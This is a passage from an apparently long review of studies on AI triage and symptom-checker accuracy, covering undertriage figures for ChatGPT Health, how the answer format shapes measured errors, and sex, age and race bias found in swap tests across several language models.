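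Doctors have the same difficulty. Of the studies that Harada and colleagues reviewed, 31 linked atypical presentations to more frequent diagnostic errors by clinicians, and only one reported no effect. Shikino and colleagues did not give their cases to a new group of doctors, so their study can't show whether GPT-4's accuracy fell more than a doctor's would have.

There seems to be no repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Studies of newer models mostly report overall accuracy without separating typical from atypical cases:

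- eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* describes a test on 76 patients from a Boston hospital. Using only what was known at triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two physicians.
- Wang, Shue and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary evaluation of ChatGPT model iterations in emergency department diagnostics*, compared models from GPT-3.5 to the o1 series on 30 emergency patients, too few to divide into useful groups.
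- Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* covers 21 models, which diagnosed well from complete information but were poor at listing the possibilities when information was lacking. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* adds that the test used 29 standardized cases.

In *SymptomAI* (2026), Google's Gemini included the correct diagnosis among its first five for 91.5% of 50 short vignettes and 81.6% of 301 complex case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 10-point drop is only loosely relevant here, because a complex case is not the same as a common illness with unusual symptoms. Still, newer models diagnose many difficult cases.

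### The four vignettes behind ChatGPT Health's 52%

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely reported test of urgency advice. The researchers began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it on January 7, 2026. According to their log, it was running a small version of GPT-5.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added results such as vital signs and blood tests. They ran each of these 60 versions in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's sex, the patient's race (Black or not stated), whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood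 for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room now.

ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies. But for half of the vignettes, the three physicians who set the correct answers accepted either of two neighboring levels. The emergency room was the only acceptable answer for just four vignettes, which came from two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Sixteen variants of four vignettes make 64 answers, and the study's supplementary tables show where the 33 errors fell:

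| Vignette | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (52%) |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The error rate for ketoacidosis alone was 5 out of 32, or 16%. One reviewer objected in the published peer review that the 960 answers were not separate tests, because most of the variations hardly changed the result.

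After the same reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers. The researchers ran these cases on January 27, so OpenAI may have changed the model since the original tests. Adding them to the original emergencies would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real life, because both depend on which cases the researchers chose.

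The asthma patient was 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, a warning that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health identified this warning sign but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had high blood sugar, ketones and acidic blood. ChatGPT Health sometimes named the condition correctly but called it early or mild and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made this error only when it had the test results, and some of its answers described the normal potassium level as reassuring.

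In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy contrasts textbook emergencies with "more nuanced situations where the danger is not immediately obvious". That description fits the errors, but the textbook and nuanced cases involved different diseases, so the study can't show that nuance caused the errors.

The patients in the missed cases had typical symptoms. Wheezing is the standard symptom of asthma, and thirst and frequent urination are standard signs of high blood sugar. But these patients lacked the signs of advanced illness. The broadest definition of an atypical presentation includes such cases, but recognizing how quickly a familiar illness could get worse is a different skill from recognizing an illness without its familiar symptoms.

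None of the scenarios was a heart attack. The closest was new chest pain during exercise, for which the correct answer was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The scenario patient with a torn aorta had sudden, tearing chest pain that spread to the back, but fewer than half of the Californian patients with the same condition had chest pain as a main complaint. ChatGPT Health's perfect score on textbook emergencies therefore does not show how it would handle the woman of 78 who is tired, breathless and sick.

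The system also often overestimated the urgency of minor cases. When the correct answer was to stay at home, it recommended a doctor 65% of the time. Without test results, that figure was 95%. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system tends towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contained fewer very urgent and very minor cases.

### How the answer format changes the result

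According to the medical magazine Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues had instructed the model to rely only on the message, to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions, and to state its confidence. They tried no other wording. They argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real patients, whose accounts are often less complete.

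Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered, using general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rather than ChatGPT Health. In their first study, they wrote an asthma emergency and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats, one that required a letter and one that let the model answer freely.

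| Model | Correct when forced to choose a letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three models consistently advised emergency care in their own words but usually chose the letter for a less urgent option. Anyone who scored only the letters would have concluded that the models could not recognize the emergency.

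However, forcing the models to choose a letter did not always cause the error. When the researchers rewrote the asthma case as a short message from a patient, all five models chose the correct letter in all five attempts. With a longer patient-style message, Claude Opus chose the wrong letter every time. These versions also used a different background instruction, so the wording may not be the only cause of these results.

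In the first study's 17 scenarios, the models chose the correct level 63.6% of the time with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% of the time with natural messages and free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded in an early version of the paper that natural conversation fixes AI triage, but they withdrew that claim after a second study. In that study, they gave the original 60 vignettes to six models. They rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

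| Format | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Undertriage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text made the results worse. On the four emergency vignettes, it tripled the undertriage rate, to almost the same figure that had alarmed people about ChatGPT Health. (The fairest comparison for ChatGPT Health is one error in four, its result on the basic variant of each vignette, because the replication did not run all 16.)

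Much of the increase is due to the scale, which has no level between going to the emergency room now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scorers usually counted this as the 24-to-48-hour level, and so as an error. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency room every time.

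Same-day advice with clear conditions is far safer than advice to wait two days. But the patient still has to make a decision, and someone who feels ill may not take the reading or may misunderstand it. A physician judged two of these answers to be safe, but two are too few to settle whether such answers are safe. The models also produced a new answer for each format, so the study can't separate changes in their advice from changes in how the scorers labeled it.

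Format does not explain the results for the asthma case with symptoms only. The six models sent this patient to the emergency room in 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt, 2 of 12 with the patient's wording and a letter answer, and none of 12 with the patient's wording and a free-text answer. Either the models share a weakness or the required answer is too strict. The physician on the replication team thought it was too strict, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after using the inhaler. This version also lacks the carbon dioxide reading that makes the other version so worrying, yet it has the same required answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues based that answer on asthma guidelines, and three physicians had agreed on it.

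The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI advisors miss emergencies, although the replication does not show that they are safe. With the original prompt, the six models handled ketoacidosis correctly every time on the basic variants of the vignettes, but so did ChatGPT Health, which made all its errors on that case in other variants. The asthma problem was more widespread. The models tested were current in early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

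A model's stated confidence gives patients little warning of an error. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and even this small difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 answers that underrated a psychiatric emergency, all given with high stated confidence.

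### Relatives who play down the symptoms, and the patient's sex

People often ask a friend or relative before they ask a doctor, and may repeat what they were told to a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in vignettes with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation more often when the prompt included a remark playing down the symptoms. Its recommendation differed from the one it gave for the basic variant in 13.3% of answers with such a remark and 3.3% of answers without one (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

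This effect was less dangerous than the odds ratio suggests. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 were less urgent and 19 more urgent. Only 3 of the 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the lowest level the physicians accepted. In the urgent vignettes with a single correct answer, undertriage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

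The remark affected Claude Opus 4.6 more strongly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette with symptoms only, and the model recommended the emergency room in all eight without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. In the matching asthma vignette, it did so in five of eight without the remark and two of eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room every time. The researchers ran each variant only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop from eight to one is hard to dismiss. It suggests that a remark like this can change some models' correct answers even in a clear emergency.

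The patient's sex had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's triage. In the urgent vignettes with a single correct answer, it undertriaged men in 16 of 112 answers and women in 19 of 112. The odds ratio for women was 1.96 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), which is compatible with anything from half to more than seven times men's odds of undertriage. Because 33 of the 35 errors came from the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, women and men with a heart attack or chest pain could still receive different advice.

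### Older symptom checkers and heart attacks without typical symptoms

The most direct comparison of typical and atypical emergencies comes from symptom checkers, an older kind of software that asks a series of questions and returns possible diagnoses. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, entered the details of 100 consecutive heart attack patients into eight free symptom checkers, seven of which also give triage advice. It is unclear how much AI these programs used, and some symptom checkers rely on decision rules that people wrote.

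On average, the seven programs recommended urgent care for 88.3% of the patients with typical symptoms and 52.7% of those with atypical symptoms. (The paper's abstract gives 84% for typical cases, but only the higher figure fits the overall rate of 82.6%.) Among patients with atypical symptoms, the average was 61.0% for men and 34.3% for women. Two of the programs gave none of the women with atypical symptoms appropriate advice.

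Only 16 patients had atypical symptoms, and five of them were women. The 34.3% is 12 correct out of 35 answers, all about those five women. One woman with especially misleading symptoms could account for much of the difference between women and men. The gap between typical and atypical cases is more convincing because it was large in both sexes. However, 97 of the 100 patients had a STEMI, so we can learn little from the study about the heart attacks that doctors find hardest to confirm.

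The symptom checkers missed 11.7% of typical cases and 47.3% of atypical ones, a gap of 35.6 percentage points. If an AI advisor had the same gap, it would miss modestly more heart attacks in women than in men, because women's heart attacks more often occur without chest pain. The pooled 5-point difference between women and men in how often this happens would make the miss rate for women about 1.8 points higher, and the US registry's 11-point difference would make it about 4 points higher. This treats "atypical" and "without chest pain" as the same thing, which is only roughly true.

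Researchers have not measured whether current language models miss atypical emergencies more often than typical ones. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026) lists this as an open question and notes that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations. The existing studies vary too many things at once. The 25 cases given to GPT-4 were all atypical and involved many different diseases. The easy and hard emergencies given to ChatGPT Health also differed in disease and severity. Removing test results from a vignette can lower a model's accuracy even if the symptoms are typical, because the model has less information.

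A better experiment would use pairs of patients with the same illness, equally severe and described in equal detail, who differed only in their symptoms. One patient might have crushing chest pain and the other breathlessness and nausea. Even a perfect advisor might rate the second patient as less urgent, because breathlessness and nausea usually have a less dangerous cause than a heart attack, so some gap between typical and atypical cases is reasonable. Researchers could give the same pairs to experienced doctors, along with similar cases that turned out to be harmless, to help show whether a model's gap is larger than the difference in risk justifies.

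## Does the same case get different advice when the patient is a woman?

A swap test like the one in Bordeaux can show whether a model treats women differently. Researchers might give the model a description of the 78-year-old woman who is tired, breathless and sick, then replace "woman" with "man" and count how often the urgency rating changes.

A flip rate alone doesn't show who comes off worse. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 pairs and the rating changes in 120, a flip rate of 12%. If the woman's version gets the less urgent rating in 82 of those pairs and the man's version in 38, women are worse off by 44 pairs in 1,000, or 4.4 percentage points. If the split is 60 and 60, the flip rate is still 12%, but neither sex loses on average. Some researchers report the split as a ratio, here 82 ÷ 38, or about 2.2. With a flip rate *F* and a ratio *r*, the net difference is

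*F* × (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1).

Some flips have nothing to do with the patient's sex, because a model that runs on a company's servers can rate the same text differently on two occasions, even with its randomness setting at zero. Random flips should affect the women's and men's versions about equally often, so they raise the flip rate but mostly cancel out in the net difference.

### Five models and 9,346 pairs

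*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on cases from a Boston emergency department. Each case was a few lines long and gave the patient's first name, age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and medicines. The models assigned each case an ESI level from 1 to 5. The hospital records contain no names, so the researchers invented names to fit each patient's sex and race, and changed the name whenever they swapped the sex. They did not swap the sex in 22 cases, such as those involving prostate problems.

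The two middle columns below come from applying the published ratios to the flip rates. The last column is the flip rate after the researchers removed the name, age and sex, which should make both versions of a case identical.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman's version less urgent | Man's version less urgent | Flip rate with identical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
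| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Only DeepSeek and Gemini clearly rated women as less urgent than men. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44) and Gemini's was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52). Nemotron tended to rate women as slightly more urgent, and the small differences for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

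Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to the patient's sex, because every flip rate exceeded the 5% they had allowed in advance for random variation. But the last column shows that DeepSeek and Mistral changed their ratings about as often when the text stayed the same, and Nemotron did so even more often, which makes the conclusion hard to accept for those three models. The researchers measured random variation directly only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice. Only 2 of the 499 usable pairs differed, so most of Gemini's flips are probably a real response to the name and sex, though they went in both directions.

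The evidence that DeepSeek is biased against women is still convincing, because random variation should not favor either sex. Its flips split evenly when the two versions had identical text, but more than two-thirds put the woman lower when the sex was stated.

Even a model with no random variation can change its answer when an irrelevant line of text is added. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on children's emergency cases. The study did not vary the child's sex, but it added single lines about things like race, insurance and language, and told the models to ignore them. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave exactly the same ratings in five repeat runs of 352 cases. A line saying that the family needed an interpreter changed 25.9% of its ratings, but a line giving the language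 as English changed 19.0%, so the first figure alone is not strong evidence of bias. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the ten, changed its rating in 41% of all comparisons.

However, the English line mostly made Qwen's ratings less urgent, while the interpreter line mostly made them more urgent. Comparing two labels therefore reveals more than comparing a label with no label.

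Young and Matthews overstate how much larger the bias they found is than the one in the Bordeaux experiment, because they compare their ratios with a difference in percentage points. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found a net difference of 1.1 points in Bordeaux, or a ratio of about 1.3. Gemini's net difference was 1.7 points, with almost the same ratio. Only DeepSeek, at 4.4 points, was clearly worse than the Bordeaux model, which had learned from French nurses.

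Further tests suggest DeepSeek was reacting mainly to the stated sex. When Young and Matthews changed the sex but kept the name, the ratio was 1.57. When they replaced the name with another of the same sex and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha, it was 1.02. Gemini showed no bias when only the sex changed, and they suggest its bias comes from the name and sex together. But they ran Gemini's extra tests through a different online service from the original test, and the switch alone may have changed some ratings. All three extra tests had flip rates of 18% to 19%, well above the 11.7% for changing name and sex together.

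### Chest pain

Both models with a clear bias against women showed the largest bias on chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio was 4.83. The researchers tried to include equal numbers of eight kinds of complaint, so there were perhaps 1,170 pairs with chest pain. If so, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in about 8% of them and the man's in about 1%.

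DeepSeek's net difference of 7 points is smaller than the 13-point gap in urgent ratings among the human clinicians in the experiment with patients' pictures. But the measures differ, because DeepSeek's figure counts any change of level, including a change from 2 to 3, which could send a patient with chest pain to the waiting room, and a change from 4 to 5, which would hardly matter to her.

DeepSeek's bias was weaker for other complaints. Its ratio was 3.88 for neurological complaints such as headache and dizziness, and 2.41 for abdominal pain. It was 1.45 for psychiatric complaints, where Young and Matthews had expected one of the largest gaps. The other three models had no consistent pattern by complaint.

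The researchers also checked whether women and men whom a model rated at the same level were equally likely to be admitted to the hospital. If a model rated sick women too low, the women at each level should need admission more often than the men. For DeepSeek, the admission rates of women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at every level. This is only slightly reassuring, because DeepSeek's net shift affected about 4 pairs in 100, too few to change the admission rates much, and doctors' own decisions about whom to admit may favor one sex.

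### One headache at three ages

The largest differences come from a test of a single case. Wong wrote a short message from a patient who has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and spots before the eyes. Painkillers don't relieve the headache. Only the last sentence, which gave the patient's age and sex, changed between versions. Three models received each version 30 times and had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the emergency room.

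| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

Claude sent the 25-year-old man to the emergency room in 29 of 30 answers and the 25-year-old woman in 2 of 30. Claude had no gap at age 38, and GPT's gap at that age could be due to chance. None of the models had a gap at 65.

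The models gave every version of the case, including the young woman's, a severity score between about 7 and 9 out of 10. Many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for women also called for urgent or prompt assessment. The models had only three actions to choose from, so an appointment today and an appointment next month count as the same answer. The gap may therefore be smaller in practice than it appears, though a young woman who reads "doctor's appointment" may well wait for one.

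### How a different diagnosis can lower the urgency

Wong attributes the gap to diagnostic substitution, in which the model settles on a different, less urgent diagnosis because of who the patient is. For this headache, it would work as follows:

1. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. The cause could be a tumor, a clot in the veins of the brain, or idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises without a tumor or any other visible cause.
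2. The patient's age and sex change which cause is most likely. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age.
3. For a young woman, the model names IIH as the diagnosis.
4. Doctors usually manage IIH in outpatient clinics, so the model recommends an appointment.

The last step is wrong because it bases triage on what the patient probably has rather than on what could harm her if she waits. IIH can permanently damage her sight if treatment comes too late, and nobody has yet ruled out a tumor.

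The explanation fits the results by age. IIH is uncommon at 65 in either sex, so there is no reason to favor that diagnosis for a woman, and the gap disappears. If the model generally gave less weight to women's symptoms, the gap would probably have appeared at 65 too.

Substitution fits the models' stated diagnoses less well. Gemini named IIH in all 30 answers for the woman of 25 and in 23 of 30 for the man. It also mentioned a possible mass in 26 of the woman's answers, but never sent her to the emergency room. Claude named IIH every time for both 25-year-olds. The difference was that it also mentioned a possible mass in 29 of the man's 30 answers. For the woman of 38, Claude named IIH in 26 of 30 answers and recommended the emergency room in all 30. The same diagnosis came with different advice, so substitution describes only some of what happened.

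The diagnosis a model writes may also not be the real reason for its recommendation. The experiments on race and patients' likelihood of becoming belligerent showed that a model's explanation can leave out a detail that changed its answer. Wong did not test diagnostic substitution directly, either by giving the model the diagnosis and checking whether the gap between men and women remained, or by asking for the urgency before any diagnosis. The mechanism is therefore plausible but unproven.

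### Heart patients' notes

Swapping the patient's sex can also change how highly a model ranks the correct diagnosis. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, took notes on 50 real patients with heart or blood vessel disease and made a male and a female version of each. They asked GPT-4o for its ten most likely diagnoses, 100 times per version, and compared how highly it ranked the patient's discharge diagnosis in the two versions.

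GPT-4o ranked the condition significantly differently for men and women in 11 of the 50 cases. It ranked the condition lower for the woman in eight cases and higher in three, and all three were blood clots in the lungs or legs. If sex had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 23% of the time, so these cases are weak evidence of a general bias against women.

Most of the differences were small. The largest was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, which ranked 9.1 on average for the woman and 6.2 for the man. A STEMI, the kind of heart attack that needs the fastest treatment, ranked 2.8 for the woman and 2.0 for the man. For an NSTEMI, another kind of heart attack, the ranks were 10.9 and 10.5 on a list of ten, which suggests that GPT-4o usually left the correct diagnosis out for both sexes. For coronary artery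 disease, the ranks differed by only 0.04, and the published confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.89 doesn't contain that figure.

Anxiety is the most relevant wrong diagnosis because doctors have often blamed it for women's heart symptoms. In 4 of the 11 cases, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman than for the man. In a case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, that diagnosis ranked about sixth for the woman and eighth for the man. Atrial fibrillation was at or near the top of the list for both, so a doctor reading down the list would have seen it before anxiety or panic disorder. The experiment did not measure how urgent the advice was, and a lower rank for the correct disease doesn't always make the advice less urgent.

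Krieger and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to invent 15,000 patients each, spread over 15 conditions. GPT-4 invented too many men for 14 of the 15. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients, compared with about half of real ones. GPT-4o did somewhat better overall, but 93% of its heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real ones. As with the invented multiple sclerosis cases, these percentages may overstate how wrong the models are about each disease's sex ratio. The invented patients could still do harm, because medical teachers use GPT-4 to write practice cases, and students who train on cases like these would see few women with heart disease.

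### Models that rate women as more urgent

In some tests, models gave women more urgent ratings than men with the same case. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, made 12 versions of each case from a public sample of the Boston records, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They tested seven models, four of them both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Sex made a statistically significant difference in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and instruction, and women got the more urgent ratings in all four. The largest gap was for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose average rating was 2.68 for women and 2.95 for men. That gap, about a quarter of a level, is some 25 times as large as the Bordeaux gap and in the opposite direction.

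The effects of race and sex also combined. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Lee and colleagues note that this reverses the usual pattern in health care. They suggest, but did not test, that developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid discrimination. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the result still matters because it came from the same hospital's records as *EQUITRIAGE*. Differences between the patients therefore can't easily explain why the two studies disagree, though the models and the wording of the cases differed.

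The best-known study of this kind provides little evidence about women as a group. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues varied patients' race, sex, sexuality, income and housing. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes the version published in April 2025, which tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when the case did not call for them. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. UCSF's article does not mention any difference between women and men.

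The direction of a bias can change with the complaint, even for the same patient label. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented cases of dizziness. This time the models recommended mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients. Biases also depend on the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* studied three Chinese models, and one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

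### When sex is real evidence

Some diseases are more common in one sex, so a model should sometimes give women and men different probabilities for the same disease. It is difficult to decide when the difference justifies different advice. Some invented numbers for the headache show why it may not. Suppose that among a million young men and a million young women, these symptoms come from a tumor in 20 men and 20 women, and from IIH in 10 men and 80 women.

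| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tumor | 20 | 20 |
| Patients with IIH | 10 | 80 |
| Chance that a patient with these symptoms has a tumor | 67% | 20% |
| Patients who need urgent assessment | 30 | 100 |

The model would be right that a tumor is less likely in a woman with these symptoms. But just as many women as men have one, and the additional women, whose symptoms come from IIH, could lose their sight. Even counting only tumors, a woman's 20% chance is well above the 9% threshold for a visit if a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless visit.

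Chest pain is a harder case because women's average risk is lower, at about half of men's among the matched Australian patients. Someone with one free bed and two otherwise identical patients would have a reason to see the man first. But an AI advising someone at home isn't choosing between two patients, and the risk for either sex is high enough to justify considering heart tests.

In *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024) described pairs of patients, each a woman and a man with the same kind of chest pain. They made the women about 13 years older on average, so that guidelines gave both patients in a pair almost the same chance of a blocked heart artery. When asked which patient had the higher risk, GPT-4 chose the woman in all five pairs and gave her age as the reason. When the researchers added a psychiatric disorder, such as depression,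 to the same pairs, it chose the man in 14 of 25 comparisons.

No psychiatric disorder is known to raise men's risk of heart disease that much more than women's, so the change is hard to justify medically. The change suggests that a history of anxiety could lead a model to take a woman's chest pain less seriously. But there were only five original pairs, the researchers asked each question once, and GPT-4 had to choose between two patients with nearly equal risks, so even a slight effect could have changed its answer.

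### Which answer was right

As in the Bordeaux experiment, a flip doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong. Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the headache, and acknowledges that the correct rate of emergency referral could be closer to the men's or the women's. Young and Matthews had the triage nurses' ratings, which the models matched exactly in only 35% to 44% of cases, but those ratings may contain the bias that Young and Matthews were looking for. They also knew which patients the hospital had admitted, so they could have run a better test by checking what happened to the patients whose ratings flipped, although the result would apply only to each patient's real sex.

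The headache results also depend on a single message. Thirty answers to one case show only how consistently a model responds to that case, so the 90-point gap in Claude's answers doesn't estimate how much worse Claude treats young women in general. Wong chose a condition in which sex strongly affects the likely diagnosis, so one would expect a large gap. The models also had to answer without first asking about weight or medicines, which would help to separate IIH from other causes.

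A swap test changes the patient's gender but keeps the description the same, so it can't detect errors that arise because women describe their symptoms differently. A model with a flip rate of zero, meaning its advice never changed with the swap, could still miss more women than men if women's cases are more often the kind it gets wrong.

### Whether the bias is general

These results show a bias in some models but don't support a general bias against women. The size of the bias depends heavily on the complaint and the patient's age. Two of the five models in *EQUITRIAGE* rated women as less urgent than men, while three of the seven that Lee and colleagues tested rated them as more urgent. Sex had no statistically significant effect in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, but that study was too small to rule one out.

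Age can change the result in opposite directions. Wong's gap was largest at 25 and gone at 65. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini showed no bias against women under 45, but its ratio rose to 1.66 between 45 and 64 and 2.13 from 65 onward. DeepSeek's ratio was highest in middle age, at 2.90. Young and Matthews suggest that the models may too readily attribute older women's symptoms to harmless causes, such as muscle pain or anxiety. They have no direct evidence for this, but tests of a disease that mainly affects young women could easily show a different age pattern from tests of a range of everyday complaints. A developer who tested only young women with headaches, or only older women with chest pain, would get a misleading picture of the model.

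The chest pain findings are the most worrying, because two models from different companies had a strong bias in the same direction. They are also the findings that women's lower average risk could best explain. All the models in these studies are small, inexpensive or old compared with the best available at the end of 2026. Wong chose cheaper models because companies are more likely to build them into symptom checkers.

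Patients with unclear symptoms may be the most likely to get different advice because of who they are. In the dizziness study by Tessler and colleagues, labels such as homelessness changed the advice most when the diagnosis was ambiguous. A model can rely more on the patient's identity when her symptoms fit several illnesses, as tiredness, breathlessness and nausea do. None of these studies reports a swap test on heart attacks without chest pain.

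## What has been tested for older patients and people with diabetes

Researchers have often changed a patient's sex in a test case to see whether a model's advice changes, but they have seldom done the same with age or diabetes. Results for age and diabetes are also harder to interpret, because both often affect how urgent a complaint is.

### Whether models are more cautious with older people

Some models are more likely to send older people to hospital. In Wong's headache experiment, all three models chose the emergency room in at least 90% of answers for 65-year-old patients, which Wong attributes to a change in the likely diagnosis. In the study by Achtari and colleagues, GPT-4 rated older women's heart risk above younger men's, and the stated reason was age. Together, these results are based on one headache case and five pairs of patients.

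The Boston nurses were more cautious with older people, but not by enough to match the added danger, so they still underrated them. A model could make the same mistake even if it rates older patients as more urgent. To find out, researchers would have to compare the rise in urgency with the rise in risk, and neither experiment did so.

A higher age can also lead a model to recommend less treatment. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested six models that take speech as input and found that four of them varied their surgery recommendations significantly with the patient's age. One model recommended surgery for 73.5% of elderly patients, 11.8 percentage points lower than for younger patients. When the models had to reason step by step, the average gap shrank from 4.9 to 3.7 points, but the number of models with a significant gap rose from four to five. Some of the difference may be justified, because surgery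 is riskier for older people. The study also tested a decision that surgeons make long after triage.

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, changed patients' ages directly, though not for triage. The researchers made 20 copies of the admission notes of each of 1,001 intensive care patients, using five ages drawn at random from each of four bands between 18 and 91. Eight models then predicted whether the patient would die in the hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. Across all the details changed, including vital signs, the models differed widely in how consistently their predictions responded. Every patient was already in intensive care, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have sent them to the hospital. The same method would work well for triage, because testing 20 ages per case would show the age at which urgency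 starts to rise and how steeply it rises.

*Dr. Bias* (2025) also varied the age, sex and ethnicity of the person asking, but it compared features of the language, such as readability, rather than the urgency of the advice.

### What *EQUITRIAGE* shows about age

The cases in *EQUITRIAGE* cover adults of all ages. Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex but kept the age the same, and sorted the results into three age bands. The results therefore show how the gap between women and men varies with age, not how models treat older people compared with younger ones.

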